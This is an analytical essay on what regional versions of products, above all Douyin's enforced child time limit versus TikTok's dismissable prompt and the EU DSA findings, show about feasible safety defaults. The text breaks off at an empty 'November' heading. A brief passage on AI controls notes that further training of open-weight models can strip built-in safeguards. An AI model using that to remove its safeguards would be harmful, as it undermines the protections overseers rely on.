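# Regional versions of the same AI product and what they show about feasible safety defaults

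## How companies make regional versions, and what a difference between them can prove

In China, ByteDance's short-video app Douyin shuts out verified users under 14 after 40 minutes a day, a limit the company announced in 2021 (BBC, *China: Children given daily time limit on Douyin*). On TikTok, ByteDance's sister app for other countries, teenagers get a prompt after 60 minutes and can continue by entering a passcode (Keenan, 2023, *New features for teens and families on TikTok*).

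A default is what a product does when the user changes nothing. A regional version is the form of a product that users in one jurisdiction get, either as a separate app or as the same app with different settings. Many regional differences concern language, prices or local taste. Others concern protection, such as a time limit for children or a refusal to generate certain images. A safer default is one meant to lower the risk of a stated harm, whether or not it does.

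Protective differences like these come up in arguments over regulation because a company can't easily call a safeguard impractical when it already uses that safeguard elsewhere. How much a difference counts against the company depends on how the company created it and what its critics want to prove.

*FREELENS* (Guo, Nong and colleagues) compared the code of 21,120 free Android apps across ten countries and found regional differences in 1,120 of them, about 5%. Stronger privacy protections tended to appear only in countries with strict rules.

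### Where the difference sits

The most visible method is a separate app. Douyin and TikTok have separate accounts and content, and their users cannot contact each other. In *TikTok vs Douyin*, Lin (2021) reverse-engineered the Android apps for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and found many identical pieces of code. Lin guessed that ByteDance starts from a common code base and customises it for each market. TikTok itself came in two builds, one for app stores in East and Southeast Asia and one for the other countries tested. Both connected to the same global platform, but only the build that served Europe let users opt out of personalised advertising, probably because of European privacy law. A single number fixed in the code controlled some of the differences in behaviour. It was 0 for Douyin, 1 for the Asian build of TikTok and 2 for the other build, and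 it determined, for instance, which server received the app's logs.

Many other companies publish separate apps by country. *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 81,963 "GeoTwins", apps that share a brand and a function but are released under different identifiers in different countries. The twins can differ in ways a user would not notice. For example, the Japanese version of the game *Unison League* requests the phone's precise location, and the English version does not.

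A company can also ship one app and control its features from its servers. When a user logged in, TikTok fetched a list of parameters that switched features on or off, including the option to share a video to Facebook. Lin also found parameters with Douyin's name in TikTok's code, but they had no effect because the code that would have read them had been removed. This method lets a company change what users in one country get without requiring them to install an update.

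Other differences depend on the user's account. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* sets the age threshold for child protections on payments at 13 in some national app stores and at 16 in others. To apply a rule like this, a company needs the user's age as well as their country, so it matters a good deal whether the age comes from a checked identity document or from a birthday the user typed in.

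Developers of AI products can also train regional behaviour into the model, but this is awkward because one set of trained parameters usually serves every country. *Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of pseudoephedrine, a drug that is sold over the counter in some countries and restricted or banned in others. In June 2025, several AI systems answered questions about it only for the United States. A developer could train the model on a specification of local norms so that it identifies which questions depend on place, but the specification would have to cover many regions and periods. Alternatively, the system could look up the local rules when a user asks, which works better when rules change.

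It is simpler to leave the model unchanged and adjust what surrounds it, namely the standing instructions that companies place ahead of each conversation and the filters that check requests and answers. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed such controls at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found output filters in commercial use at all four. Google's cloud service lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm. Once a filter has an adjustable threshold, the company needs only to apply a different value in each country to make a regional version.

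A licence lets a developer restrict by contract who may use a model and where. If the developer hosts the model, it can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. If it releases the model with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run the trained parameters, it has little to rely on besides the legal text. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which Ansari notes can remove safeguards inside the model, although controls on a surrounding platform may survive.

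Companies can also geoblock a feature or service, which means switching it off for users who appear to be in certain countries. Google's app store omits the "Install" button from an app's page in countries where the app isn't offered, and Alecci and colleagues used this to map availability across seven locations. OpenAI lists the countries where it offers access. Geoblocking is weak evidence about safer defaults, because it shows that a company can withhold a product but not whether it could have offered a safer one.

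### How a company decides where someone is

All these methods depend on guessing the user's location or home country, and each signal used to guess can fail in a different way.

A connection's network address shows roughly where it enters the internet. A virtual private network (VPN) easily defeats this signal by relaying traffic through a server in another place. Lin could search and download from other countries' app stores by switching a VPN and using an unofficial client for Google's store. Even an accurate address cannot distinguish a tourist from a resident.

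The country of an app store account is the one where the user registered, so it becomes outdated when they move. According to iClarified, European consumer authorities have objected that Apple's customers can use only the interface for their account's country and face "significant challenges" in changing the country.

A phone number's prefix likewise shows where a person got the number, and emigrants often keep theirs. The phone's settings can also mislead. Lin's test phone had a Toronto connection and time zone, but Douyin sent the phone's region as Taiwan, apparently because its language setting was Taiwanese.

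Billing details are harder to fake. Guo and colleagues collected apps from ten countries using Google accounts registered in each country, with matching payment methods. But a card only shows where the user's bank is, and a free service with many young users will often have no card to check.

Apple combines several signals to restrict features by region. *How iOS Restricts Features by Region* (2024), a technical write-up, lists the device model, the physical location, the language and region settings and the account's country. iMore's *Apple confirms iPhone owners can travel outside the EU for 30 days* explains that the alternative app stores Apple allows in the EU require both the account and the phone to be there, with a 30-day grace period for travellers. Adam Demasi still managed to pass off an iPhone in Australia as an Italian one. According to OSnews, he had to use an Italian SIM card,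 set a Wi-Fi router to Italian rules, turn off location services and go to a basement with no mobile signal.

Few people will go to that trouble, and Demasi wanted what the European version offered. A teenager facing a time limit has the opposite incentive, which is to appear to be outside the region. A location test that keeps outsiders from using an attractive feature may therefore be much worse at enforcing a restriction on people inside the region, particularly if a VPN is enough to get around the test.

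### Four claims that people rest on a regional version

Someone who points to a regional version and says "so it can be done" could be making any of four claims. Technical feasibility means the company can build the default and run it for all its users. Commercial feasibility means the company can run the default and stay in the market profitably. Effectiveness means the default measurably reduces the harm it targets. Transferability means the default would be lawful, workable and acceptable in another jurisdiction.

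A working regional version is strong evidence that a default is technically feasible. Douyin had more than 600 million daily users when the 40-minute limit was introduced, Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. But a default that works in one country may not work everywhere. ByteDance required users to authenticate their identities to make the limit work. Elsewhere, TikTok already applies a lock when a parent sets the limit, according to Presser, its head of operations and trust and safety, so locking the app is easier than identifying which users are under 14.

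Douyin's lockout does not show how the same restriction would affect a company's profits elsewhere. DW reported that the Chinese authorities told video and livestreaming apps in general to adopt an "anti-addiction system" with real-name registration, so a child locked out of Douyin had fewer lax rivals to turn to. A company that imposed the lockout alone, in a market without such a rule, might lose those users to a competitor, and the Chinese experience gives no estimate of how many.

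The existence of a safeguard also doesn't show what effect it has. Keenan, then TikTok's head of trust and safety, cited tests in which prompting teenagers increased the use of screen-time tools by 234%. That figure doesn't show whether teenagers slept better or even watched less, and Keenan acknowledged that there was no agreed position on how much screen time is too much. Similarly, fifteen of the twenty AI control mechanisms in Ansari's survey have a technical basis in commercial use, but Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

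Censorship is probably the clearest example of a default that is feasible in other regions but unwanted there. Douyin restricts some political search terms. Lin found code for restricting search results in TikTok as well, although TikTok blocked none of the keywords tested. The technical difference between the two apps is therefore small, but hardly anyone outside China would consider that a reason for TikTok to censor searches too. A children's time limit that relies on identity checks raises a milder form of this problem, because people who like the limit may object to the checks.

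### What can mislead a comparison

The two apps' users may differ in age. Douyin has no minimum age, though minors need a guardian's consent, while TikTok's minimum is 13, as the BBC noted. Douyin's rule for under-14s therefore applies mostly to children whom TikTok's terms exclude. Thirteen-year-olds are the only group subject to both time limits, so a general comparison of children on Douyin with children on TikTok partly compares primary-school pupils with teenagers.

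TikTok and Douyin also have different competitors. Ranking Digital Rights (2021), a group that assesses technology companies' policies, found that TikTok's American rules on expression and privacy largely matched those of Instagram and YouTube. In China, Douyin's rival Kuaishou began testing child locks in the same year as Douyin. Some of the differences between ByteDance's two apps may therefore reflect different industry norms in the two countries.

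The same rule can cover different people depending on a country's identity system. A rule for users under 14 applies to people whose verified date of birth shows they are under 14 in one country, but to people who admit to being under 14 in another.

Uneven enforcement is harder to see from outside. Kumar, Virkud and colleagues examined 5,684 popular apps in 26 countries for *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps*. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *Differences in App Security/Privacy Based on Country*, they found 71 apps whose privacy policies had clauses for European law only in the EU and for Californian law only in the United States. Another 28 apps used dangerous permissions without mentioning them, although Google's policy requires apps to do so. A difference between two written policies is therefore poor evidence that the products differ, and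 products can differ even when their policies are similar. Google's Authenticator app had similar permissions and privacy policies in the United States and India, but Guo and colleagues found that only the American version hid its contents in the phone's list of recent apps.

Guo and colleagues also concluded that many regional differences in security were unintended side effects of other customisation. TikTok's two builds seem to have been partly an accident of ByteDance's purchase of the app Musical.ly. Such cases make it harder to infer a company's motives from its regional versions, because a difference reflects a motive only if someone chose it.

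### When it pays to keep a safer default regional

Suppose somebody did. A company has a safer default in one region, which it intends to go on serving, and must choose whether to apply the default elsewhere too. Applying it elsewhere costs some revenue, for instance because people use the product less. It also brings gains: users may trust the product more, and the company may avoid lawsuits or fines. The net loss is the lost revenue minus those gains. Against it stands the separation cost, which is what the company pays to keep two versions instead of one, in engineering, testing, legal work and support. The rule for a company that cares only about money is:

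*Keep the safer default regional if the net loss from applying it elsewhere is greater than the separation cost.*

In an invented example, keeping two versions separate costs a company 2 million a year. If the safer default would bring a net loss of 50 million a year in other countries, the company keeps two versions and is 48 million better off than with one. If the net loss would be 1 million, the company does better to apply the safer default everywhere, because it loses 1 million but saves 2 million. Scholars speak of a de facto Brussels effect when EU requirements lead to the second outcome and companies apply those requirements to products sold outside the EU because one version suits them better than two.

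Legal pressure outside the region can change whether a company uses the safer default there, even if the technology stays the same. If new lawsuits mean the safer default would avoid another 49 million a year in expected liability, the net loss from adopting it falls from 50 million to 1 million, and the default spreads.

An outsider can see which versions a company offers, but not the net loss it expects from applying the safer default everywhere. If the company keeps two versions even though this costs 2 million a year, the outsider can infer only that it expects to lose more than 2 million a year by applying the safer default elsewhere. The expected loss could be 3 million or 500 million, and the company would act the same way. If the company offers a single safe version instead, the outsider can infer that it expects to lose no more than 2 million a year and may expect to gain.

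The lower bound is more informative when the separation cost is higher. If a company chose to spend the 30 million a year needed to train and maintain a second AI model, one could infer that it expected a large loss from using the safer model everywhere. Some forms of separation have a visible price. Ansari records that OpenAI charges extra to keep data in a chosen region on models released since March 2026, though the price to customers is only a rough guide to the company's cost.

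Often, however, the versions are separated only by a setting, like the parameters that TikTok's servers send at login. If that separation cost a hypothetical 20,000 a year, the existence of two versions would show only that the company expects to lose more than 20,000 a year by using the safeguard elsewhere. The loss could be too small for the company to notice or large enough to ruin it. Critics who cite the regional version as proof that the safeguard is cheap are therefore claiming too much, and so is a company that cites it as proof that the safeguard is expensive. Settling the matter would take evidence of the loss itself, such as the company's internal revenue estimates or a trial of the safer default in another market.

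## Douyin's time limits for children and TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In October 2024, a failed redaction in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok exposed the result of an internal test of how much the app's time prompt reduced teenagers' viewing. TikTok tested a prompt rather than a lockout like the one on ByteDance's Douyin, so interpreting the result requires knowing how each app's limit works and who now makes TikTok's decisions.

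### Douyin, TikTok and the American TikTok

The product has had three main versions since January 2026. ByteDance runs Douyin in mainland China and TikTok in most other countries. In the United States a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, operates TikTok, because a 2024 law would have banned the app there unless ByteDance gave up control.

Silver Lake's announcement of the deal, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors that each hold 15% of the joint venture: the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third.

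The recommendation system, which chooses each user's next video, still comes from ByteDance. The venture licenses it and has committed to retraining it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a July opinion that cleared the app for federal employees' official phones, the Justice Department wrote that the retraining was under way, relying on a letter from the venture's own general counsel. In May, Senator Markey (2026) had complained to the venture that it had published no timetable and had not explained whether it would retrain the whole system or only parts of it. He also asked whether ByteDance had handed over one copy of the code or would continue to oversee it. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors allege that the deal preserves the kind of operational relationship the law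 was meant to end.

Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how far the American system now differs from the one TikTok uses elsewhere. How the deal divides responsibilities may matter more for children's time limits. The venture decides American trust and safety policy, and its chief executive is Presser, who used to run trust and safety at TikTok. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, e-commerce and "global product interoperability", which presumably includes keeping the American app compatible with the rest. It is unclear from the announcement which side controls a screen-time default.

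If the venture controls the 60-minute prompt, the people who could lock American teenagers out after an hour no longer run the advertising business that would lose the viewing time. ByteDance companies will continue to run that business, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. How the two sides share the revenue would affect how much the venture objects to losing the viewing time.

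### What the 2021 code analysis could establish

The Citizen Lab analysis of the apps' shared code is now out of date. Lin obtained the versions it examines in November 2019, nearly two years before Douyin's lockout became automatic and more than three years before TikTok announced its 60-minute prompt.

Lin ran the apps on a modified Android phone and routed its traffic through a computer that could decrypt the requests. When a request contained interesting data, Lin searched the app's code for the name of the data field and traced how the app had produced the data. To study censorship, Lin wrote a program that searched both apps for keywords that the Chinese messaging app WeChat was known to block, then compared the results.

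At login, TikTok fetched settings from a server address for A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a feature and compare what the users do. A company that can run these tests can try a new limit on some users before deciding whether to apply it to everyone.

Lin also found that Douyin, unlike TikTok, could load new code without an ordinary app update. In the small part of the code Lin examined, no server setting turned on an undesirable feature in TikTok. Lin still worried that ByteDance might activate dormant Douyin code in TikTok, by accident or on purpose.

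The analysis covered only the Android apps, and Lin could not determine how much of their code was the same. Its evidence on whether TikTok censored political posts was inconclusive. Lin was studying privacy, security and censorship, so the work doesn't establish whether TikTok contained the code for Douyin's child limits, though the common code base makes it plausible that ByteDance could transfer them with little work. A full check would be difficult because TikTok's various algorithms run to two billion lines of code, according to a government estimate quoted by Markey, and Oracle thought reviewing them would take three years.

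### How Douyin's youth mode became automatic

At first, parents had to switch on Douyin's limits. The company introduced some optional controls in 2018. In 2019 it added a "teenager mode" at the request of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, which wanted every short-video app to have an anti-addiction system by June of that year.

In *TikTok and Kuaishou now have a mode to restrict video-addicted kids*, Shen described the mode at its launch. Once a parent turned it on by setting a password, the app allowed the child 40 minutes of use a day and none between 10 pm and 6 am. Users in the mode also could not send gifts, move money into or out of their accounts, or start a livestream. Shen thought the spending limits might protect the companies as much as the children, since a teenage girl had recently given streamers on another platform $73,000 and her mother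 had sued.

A child whose parents did nothing still got the ordinary app. On 18 September 2021, ByteDance began automatically putting Douyin users under 14 who had registered under their real names into youth mode, with the same 40-minute limit and night closure. They could not leave the mode by themselves, according to RADII's *TikTok Maker ByteDance Limits Screen Time for Young Users* (2021). They could swipe from one video to the next but could not interact with the videos or with other users.

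The mode also changed what children watched. In *Chinese version of TikTok limits kids under 14 to 40 minutes*, Feng mentions science experiments, historical stories and virtual museum tours. ByteDance had meanwhile developed a separate children's app, Xiao Qu Xing ("little fun star"), with a default limit of 30 minutes on weekdays that parents could reduce to 15.

Douyin called the new rule "the strictest youth protection measure" it had ever deployed (Ng, *ByteDance caps screen time for young Douyin viewers*). But the rule could only reach children whose ages Douyin knew. ByteDance asked parents to help their children register under their real names or to turn the mode on manually. It did not immediately answer when CNN asked how it would enforce the policy (WTOP, *The Chinese version of TikTok is limiting kids to 40 minutes*, 2021).

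### What Chinese law required and what ByteDance added

The law in force in September 2021 was much less specific than Douyin's lockout. A chapter added that June to China's Minor Protection Law required providers of games, livestreams, video and social media to give underage users time management tools and to restrict features and purchases. The wording reported in Sixth Tone's *Douyin, China's TikTok, Limits Young Users to 40 Minutes a Day* doesn't specify a number of minutes or require providers to put children in a special mode automatically.

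Douyin and its rival Kuaishou both adopted the same 40-minute limit and night closure in 2019, which suggests that the regulator proposed them or that the companies agreed on them. They were probably not ByteDance's own idea either. In 2021, ByteDance made the mode compulsory for verified under-14s. Kuaishou's mode had the same limits at that point but was still optional.

That makes the automatic lockout more voluntary than it first appears, though ByteDance was still under pressure. Less than three weeks earlier, another regulator had restricted minors to three hours of online gaming a week, between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. ByteDance could reasonably have expected video to be next, and may have seen a strict rule of its own as a way to avoid a stricter one from the state.

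The legal requirements have since become firmer. Regulations in force since 1 January 2024 require online services such as Douyin to offer a "minor mode", the successor to youth mode. The services must also promptly change content, functions or rules that could make minors addicted, and publish an annual account of their anti-addiction work, according to a summary of the official briefing from the Zhengzhou government.

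In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration extended the idea beyond individual apps by issuing guidelines for phone makers, app developers and app stores, with protections for users under 16 and under 18 (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued CAC guidelines for mobile device manufacturers*). The guidelines are meant to connect protections that each company used to run separately. They are advisory, and officials quoted by Xinhua (2024) spoke of encouraging companies to build the mode and supporting them in doing so. A national standards committee followed with technical requirements in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

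This change could help enforcement, because a child who finishes 40 minutes on Douyin cannot simply open a less strict app if the phone itself is set to treat its user as a child. But somebody still has to choose that setting, and they might not do so on a phone that belongs to a parent.

### Who can dismiss TikTok's prompt

In March 2023, TikTok announced a 60-minute limit for every account belonging to a user under 18. It chose that length after consulting research and experts from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Users can extend the time by entering a passcode, which Keenan described as "an active decision".

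Teenagers can also turn off the 60-minute default. If they do and then spend more than 100 minutes on the app in a day, TikTok prompts them to set their own limit. It also sends them a weekly summary of their screen time. TikTok stops sending notifications at 9 pm to users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 pm to those aged 16 and 17, but they can still open the app.

The rule is stricter for accounts of children under 13. A parent or guardian has to set or enter the passcode that gives the child another 30 minutes (Chapman, 2023, *TikTok is installing a 1-hour time limit for children and teens*). In the United States, TikTok keeps these children in a separate service with restricted content. TikTok therefore also has a limit that a child cannot lift alone, which makes the contrast between a Chinese lockout and a Western suggestion too simple for the youngest users.

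| | Douyin, verified users under 14 | TikTok, ages 13 to 17 | TikTok, under 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before the app intervenes | 40 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Can the child continue alone? | No | Yes, with a passcode | No, a parent must enter a passcode |
| How the app knows the age | Real-name registration | Age on the account | Age on the account |

A child who gives a false age at sign-up gets the version for teenagers or the one for adults. TikTok may not have tried very hard to find such children. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes internal instructions for moderators not to act on reports of underage users unless the account itself identified the user as under 13. American law restricts the collection of data on children under 13 without their parents' involvement, so a company that learns a user is that young acquires duties towards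 that user.

### The internal test

Kentucky's lawsuit was one of those that state attorneys general filed against TikTok in October 2024 after an investigation of more than two years. The state had blacked out passages in its complaint about TikTok's internal documents, but journalists at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could copy and paste the hidden text. A judge then sealed the complaint. The claims below are Kentucky's allegations, drawn from company documents that the state selected.

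TikTok tested the time-limit prompts and found that teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. That is a drop of 1.4%. Kentucky alleges that the company did not try to make the feature more effective afterwards.

The state also alleges that TikTok never planned to judge the feature by its effect on screen time. The first of its three measures of success was whether media coverage of the feature made the public trust TikTok more. The company planned to "revisit the design" if the feature reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. One executive allegedly approved it only on condition that it had a minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics". In the documents Allyn and colleagues reviewed, a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the aim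 was to contribute to daily user numbers and retention.

TikTok spokesperson Alex Haurek replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Haurek said the company had voluntarily introduced its default time limits, along with parental controls and private accounts for users under 16, and stood by these efforts.

That objection applies to the quotations, since one employee's chat message doesn't establish a company's policy. The measured result is harder to dismiss, but neither ABC News nor Allyn and colleagues report how many teenagers took part, for how long or in which countries. ABC News describes an experiment, whereas Allyn and colleagues compare use before and after the tool was in place. If TikTok had no comparison group, something else could have raised viewing at the same time and hidden part of the effect. However, only a large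 coincidence could have reduced a strong effect to a measured drop of a minute and a half.

I think the most useful figure is the 10%, because it gives a rough idea of how much lost viewing the company would tolerate.

 

Ten per cent of 108.5 minutes is about 11 minutes, and the prompt reduced average daily use by about a seventh of that. A lock that held every teenager in the test to 60 minutes a day would have reduced it by at least 45%, and one set at Douyin's 40 minutes by at least 63%. These figures assume that nobody evades the lock, and lost minutes don't convert directly into lost revenue. Even so, a lock half as effective would have cut use by well over 10%.

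Other documents in the complaint suggest why TikTok might have cared about the time young users spent on the app. A 2020 presentation estimated that at least 95% of smartphone users under 17 already used TikTok every month, and concluded that the app had "hit a ceiling" among the young. A company with few new young users left to gain depends on how often the existing ones return and how long they stay.

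The test is therefore only weak evidence against time limits in general, because users could lift the limit it tested. According to one of TikTok's own documents, minors "do not have executive function to control their screen time". A lock might work much better, at least on the account it applies to.

### Do children get around Douyin's limits?

The simplest way for a child in China to avoid youth mode is to watch on a parent's phone, which is logged in to an adult's Douyin account. When Douyin introduced the automatic mode, one commenter on the social network Weibo, quoted by RADII, said most users under 14 were on their parents' phones anyway. That is only an anecdote, but viewing on parents' phones is the main difficulty in measuring the policy. ByteDance can count the minutes on verified children's accounts, which will fall almost by definition, but the minutes that move to adults' accounts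 look like adult viewing.

Chinese researchers have doubts about the mode too. Liu (2025), in *从限制到调控* ("From restriction to regulation"), writes that people still question its results in practice. Liu divides the mode into identifying the user, setting permissions and giving parents control, and argues that a lack of information at each stage makes the protections hard to carry out. Fang, Wu and Yang (2026), of Beijing Normal University, used survey data from 2025 and found continuing problems with the mode's content, technical protection and design, and with coordination between those responsible for it. They also cite a national survey in which 70.3% of minors watched short videos, a larger share than played games, though the figure doesn't measure how long they watched.

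The nearest large measurement comes from video games. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on most days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing at night. Zendle and colleagues compared play before and after the rule, using records of more than 7 billion hours of play, in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023). They found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in a given week after the rule took effect.

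This result is a strong reason not to assume that a legal limit will reduce use, but it doesn't show that Douyin's lockout failed. The records did not identify players' ages, so the much larger number of adults could have hidden a fall in children's play. The records also came from one part of the games industry, where companies may have applied the rule unevenly. And the study covered the 2019 limits, before the government tightened the hours and identity checks in 2021.

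A later survey is more favourable to the tighter rule. Gamma Data's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), a report on protecting minors in the games industry, drew on more than 5,000 questionnaires and found that 75.1% of minors played for no more than three hours a week. It attributes this increase of 37.2 percentage points to the measures of the previous three years. But an industry association helped to produce the report, and families have a reason to understate play that breaks the rules. About a quarter of minors still exceeded three hours, the most the rule allows in a week without a public holiday. The report lists poorly protected adult identity details as a continuing weakness.

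The gaming evidence suggests that strict limits probably reduce use for some children and that a substantial minority probably evade them. This evidence isn't enough to estimate the size of either effect on Douyin, because borrowing a parent's phone to watch videos may be easier than borrowing an identity to play a game. Douyin's compulsory rule also covers only children under 14, whose parents probably have more control over them than parents of older teenagers do.

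### What depends on real-name registration

Real-name registration lets Douyin identify children with verified accounts even if their parents have not turned on any settings. It also stops those children from avoiding the limit by entering a different birthday. TikTok could not copy this part of the system without a reliable age check.

The rest of youth mode, including the selected feed and the ban on interaction, doesn't require an identity document. Douyin's 2019 version had the same daily limit and night closure, and required only a parent with a password. TikTok could now make its 60-minute limit binding on every account with a stated age under 18, using information it already has. Some children would avoid the limit because they had lied about their age, much as some Chinese children avoid Douyin's by using a parent's account.

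A stricter limit would give teenagers more reason to lie about their age. They can dismiss TikTok's prompt in a few seconds, but they could avoid a lock by claiming to be 18. Those who lied would also lose other protections, such as the default that keeps the accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds private. A trial in one country could show how many would lie.

Identity checks would reduce the problem of children giving false ages, but to identify children reliably, a service has to check adults too, which reduces their privacy. A lock based on stated ages avoids most of that loss of privacy but misses children who have already given a false age. Rules restricting children's use also raise questions about children's own rights. *Kids, No Phones at the Dinner Table* (Craven, 2024) examines the draft of China's minor-mode guidelines against human rights treaties, including the Convention on the Rights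 of the Child, and a possible right to the internet.

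## TikTok in the European Union

Teenagers in the EU get TikTok's 60-minute prompt and can dismiss it as easily as teenagers elsewhere. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, provisionally concluded that tools like this one do too little to satisfy European law. It later added complaints about teenagers' accounts and about the feed, but by mid-November it had issued no binding decision on any of the three. The differences European users can already see come from earlier, narrower interventions.

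The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms, and the strictest apply to services that reach more than 45 million people a month in the EU. The Commission placed TikTok in that category on 25 April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), a University of Luxembourg paper. Social Media Today now puts the app's EU audience at 189 million, compared with 200 million in the United States.

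### What European users already get

The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not profile users, that is, predict their interests from data about them. TikTok offered this option in Europe by 28 August 2023 (TikTok, 2023). If a user switches it on, the For You feed, the app's main stream of videos, shows what is popular locally and worldwide. Search results reflect what is popular in the user's region and language, and the feeds of friends and followed accounts run in chronological order.

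In a post earlier that month, TikTok (2023) presented the option as part of its efforts to meet the DSA. Users outside Europe did not get the option then. Gutelle (2023) noted that they could still influence their recommendations with keyword filters and a "not interested" button.

The personalised feed is still the default, however, and Europeans who change nothing will get it. TikTok has therefore shown that it can run a feed without profiling for users who choose it, but not what would happen to viewing or revenue if everyone started with one. Counting the people who use the option wouldn't settle that, because low use could mean that people prefer the personalised feed or that they have never opened the relevant menu.

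The DSA does change the default for advertising to minors, by banning adverts that rely on profiling if the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. In response, TikTok announced that Europeans aged 13 to 17 would no longer get adverts personalised from their activity on or off the app, according to Verdict's *TikTok announces new features to appease EU Digital Services Act*. The announcement covered only European users. These teenagers still see other adverts, but TikTok has stayed in a very large market without revenue from personalising adverts to teenagers, which is reasonable evidence that it can afford to comply there.

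European users of TikTok Lite lost a feature. TikTok launched this slimmed-down app in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that gave adults points for tasks such as watching and liking videos and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because it suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing whether it was addictive. It also doubted that TikTok's age checks would keep children out. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

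On 5 August 2024 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. It made the commitments legally binding and closed the case without finding that TikTok had broken the law. The commitments did not apply outside the EU, and TikTok had already been offering rewards in Japan and South Korea. The case took 105 days, but TikTok only had to remove a new promotion from two countries and did not change the main app.

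### February: addictive design

The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024. The investigation's first result of 2026 was a preliminary finding that TikTok was breaking the DSA. The finding concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommendation system. It is provisional, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes any decision.

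The DSA does not use the term "addictive design" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so the Commission relies on two general duties. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against those risks.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) alleges that TikTok neither adequately assessed the risks of its design nor took adequate measures to reduce them. By constantly "rewarding" users with new videos, the app can put them into an "autopilot mode" that may lead to compulsive use. TikTok's risk assessment allegedly disregarded signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers the time-management tools "easy to dismiss" and thinks parental controls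 demand too much time and skill from parents. In TikTok's own test, described in Kentucky's complaint, the time-management prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, which supports the Commission's criticism of those tools.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the "basic design" of the service. Its examples are adapting the recommendation system, providing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time". That last phrase could mean phasing out infinite scroll altogether or switching it off once somebody has been scrolling for a while. The second would interfere much less with a short visit.

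A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

### July: who can see a teenager's account

The finding of 24 July is based on a separate duty to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. The rules differ by age, and some press accounts have confused them.

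Accounts of 13- to 15-year-olds start as private, but users can easily make them public. Users aged 16 and 17 choose between private and public, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in a briefing (Cuomo, 2026, *EU challenges TikTok over the safety of minors’ accounts*). Anyone on the internet, with or without a TikTok account, may be able to watch videos on either group's public accounts. TikTok may also recommend the public videos of 16- and 17-year-olds to strangers in the For You feed. It keeps younger teenagers' videos out of that feed, according to TikTok's *Protecting teens online*.

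Strangers can still find a private TikTok account in other users' lists of followers and followed accounts, and anyone can see its profile photo, according to *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

| | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting at the start | Private | User chooses private or public |
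| Who can watch videos on a public account | Anyone, even without a TikTok account | Anyone, even without a TikTok account |
| Can For You recommend those videos? | No | Yes |
| What strangers can find if the account is private | The account, through other users' lists, and its photo | The account, through other users' lists, and its photo |

McNeil (2026), in *EU says TikTok failed to shield minors’ accounts from adults*, reports Regnier as saying that anyone can see the private accounts of 16- and 17-year-olds, but Cuomo's report and the Commission's own text indicate that he meant public accounts. The children's rights group 5Rights called TikTok's settings for minors "public-by-default", which is wrong at least for minors under 16. A 2024 version of TikTok's page on teenagers listed private accounts as the default for everyone under 18.

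In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks TikTok to make three changes. By default, only TikTok users a minor has accepted should be able to see the minor's videos, even on an account now labelled public. Older minors could choose a wider audience, but only within TikTok. TikTok should also stop recommending any minor's videos in the For You feed.

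Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen summed up the case by saying that a high level of protection "should be the default". TikTok accounts for 13- to 15-year-olds are already private by default. Regnier objected that these users can change the setting, since "at that age, privacy must be maintained". That is closer to a demand for a locked setting than for a default, and the difference resembles the one between Douyin's time limit and TikTok's prompt.

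TikTok was more conciliatory this time. It told Cuomo that young people's accounts come with more than 50 preset privacy and safety features. It also said it would examine the findings and keep working with the Commission.

### November: rabbit holes

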